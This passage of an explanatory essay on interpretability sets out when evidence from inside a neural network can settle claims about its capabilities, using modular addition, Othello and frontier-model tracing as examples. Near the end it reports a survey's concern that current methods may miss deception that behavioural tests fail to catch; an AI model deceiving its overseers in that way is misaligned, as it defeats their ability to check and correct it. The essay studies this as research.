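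Even so, Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit. Researchers can therefore test a proposed explanation by applying the same kind of map to a trained network and an untrained copy, much as they compare a probe's results on real and control tasks. If the map fits both networks equally well, the map itself accounts for the fit. If a simple map fits only the trained network, training has probably produced something that resembles the proposed method.

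### What makes internal evidence decisive

Internal evidence can settle a dispute about a capability only if both sides agree which mechanisms would count. Budding, following the philosopher Martin Davies, proposes that a network has "tacit knowledge" of a rule if an internal structure that corresponds to the rule causes its answers. If its answers merely fit the rule, the network only conforms to it. A classifier that tells cats from dogs, for example, may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. People who accept this criterion know to look for a structure that causes the answers and corresponds to the rule. Without an agreed criterion, researchers can describe a mechanism in full and still disagree about whether the network understands, just as a brain scan alone doesn't show which mental process produced the activity.

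The rival explanations must also predict different things inside the network. The two methods for modular addition are precise enough to do this, because they predict different scores when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle. The hypothesis that a network "represents addition somewhere" is too vague, because some way of mapping the network's internal states onto addition will probably make it true.

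Researchers have to change the network's internal state and get the result they predicted. The map they use to interpret that state must not work equally well on an untrained network. The best interventions produce a specific error that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as when a network trained on Othello predicts a move that is legal only on the board as researchers altered it in the network's internal state.

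The evidence also has to cover the whole range of the claim. An analysis of two-digit sums supports a claim about longer sums only if researchers also show that the same mechanism handles them. In the Othello network, a finding from the middle of the game may not hold for the last few moves.

Finding one working mechanism is enough to show that a capability is present, but showing that it is absent also requires a search for other routes to the same result, because a network may have several. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a Claude model used one route that favoured sports in general and another that connected Jordan with basketball. An engineer who finds and disables one route may leave another intact. A search can also miss a mechanism by looking for the wrong representation. Li and colleagues' linear probes looked for black and white discs and failed, even though the network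 represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". A failed search counts strongly against a capability only if it would probably have found the mechanism if it existed. A proof from the network's design can rule out every route, but only for simple systems or narrow tasks.

### How far frontier models meet these conditions

The small network for modular addition meets the conditions well. For a sweeping claim about a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, the evidence falls far short:

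| Condition | Small network: "it calculates sums modulo 113" | Frontier model: "it cannot reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed link to the capability | Yes, if a general method counts as calculating | No, people disagree about what reasoning requires |
| Rivals with different internal predictions | Yes, memorised answers and two general methods | Only for narrow parts of the claim |
| Successful interventions | Yes | For particular concepts, facts and tasks |
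| Coverage of the range | All 12,769 sums | Selected prompts |
| Search for other routes | Unnecessary for a claim of presence | Far from complete |

Anthropic's methods can trace what a large model does with a particular prompt, and researchers have used them on tasks such as planning a poem and making a medical diagnosis. These analyses can settle narrow questions, such as whether a model accurately described how it did an addition problem. They don't show what the same model would do with every other prompt, even for the same kind of task.

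*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. The gap may widen as models grow. According to the survey, it is also unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious safety failures, including deception that behavioural tests miss.

Frontier models also often work with tools, written reasoning and other software, so a mechanism missing from the network may be present in the combined system. Evidence from inside the network would then support only the claim that the network can't do the task unaided.
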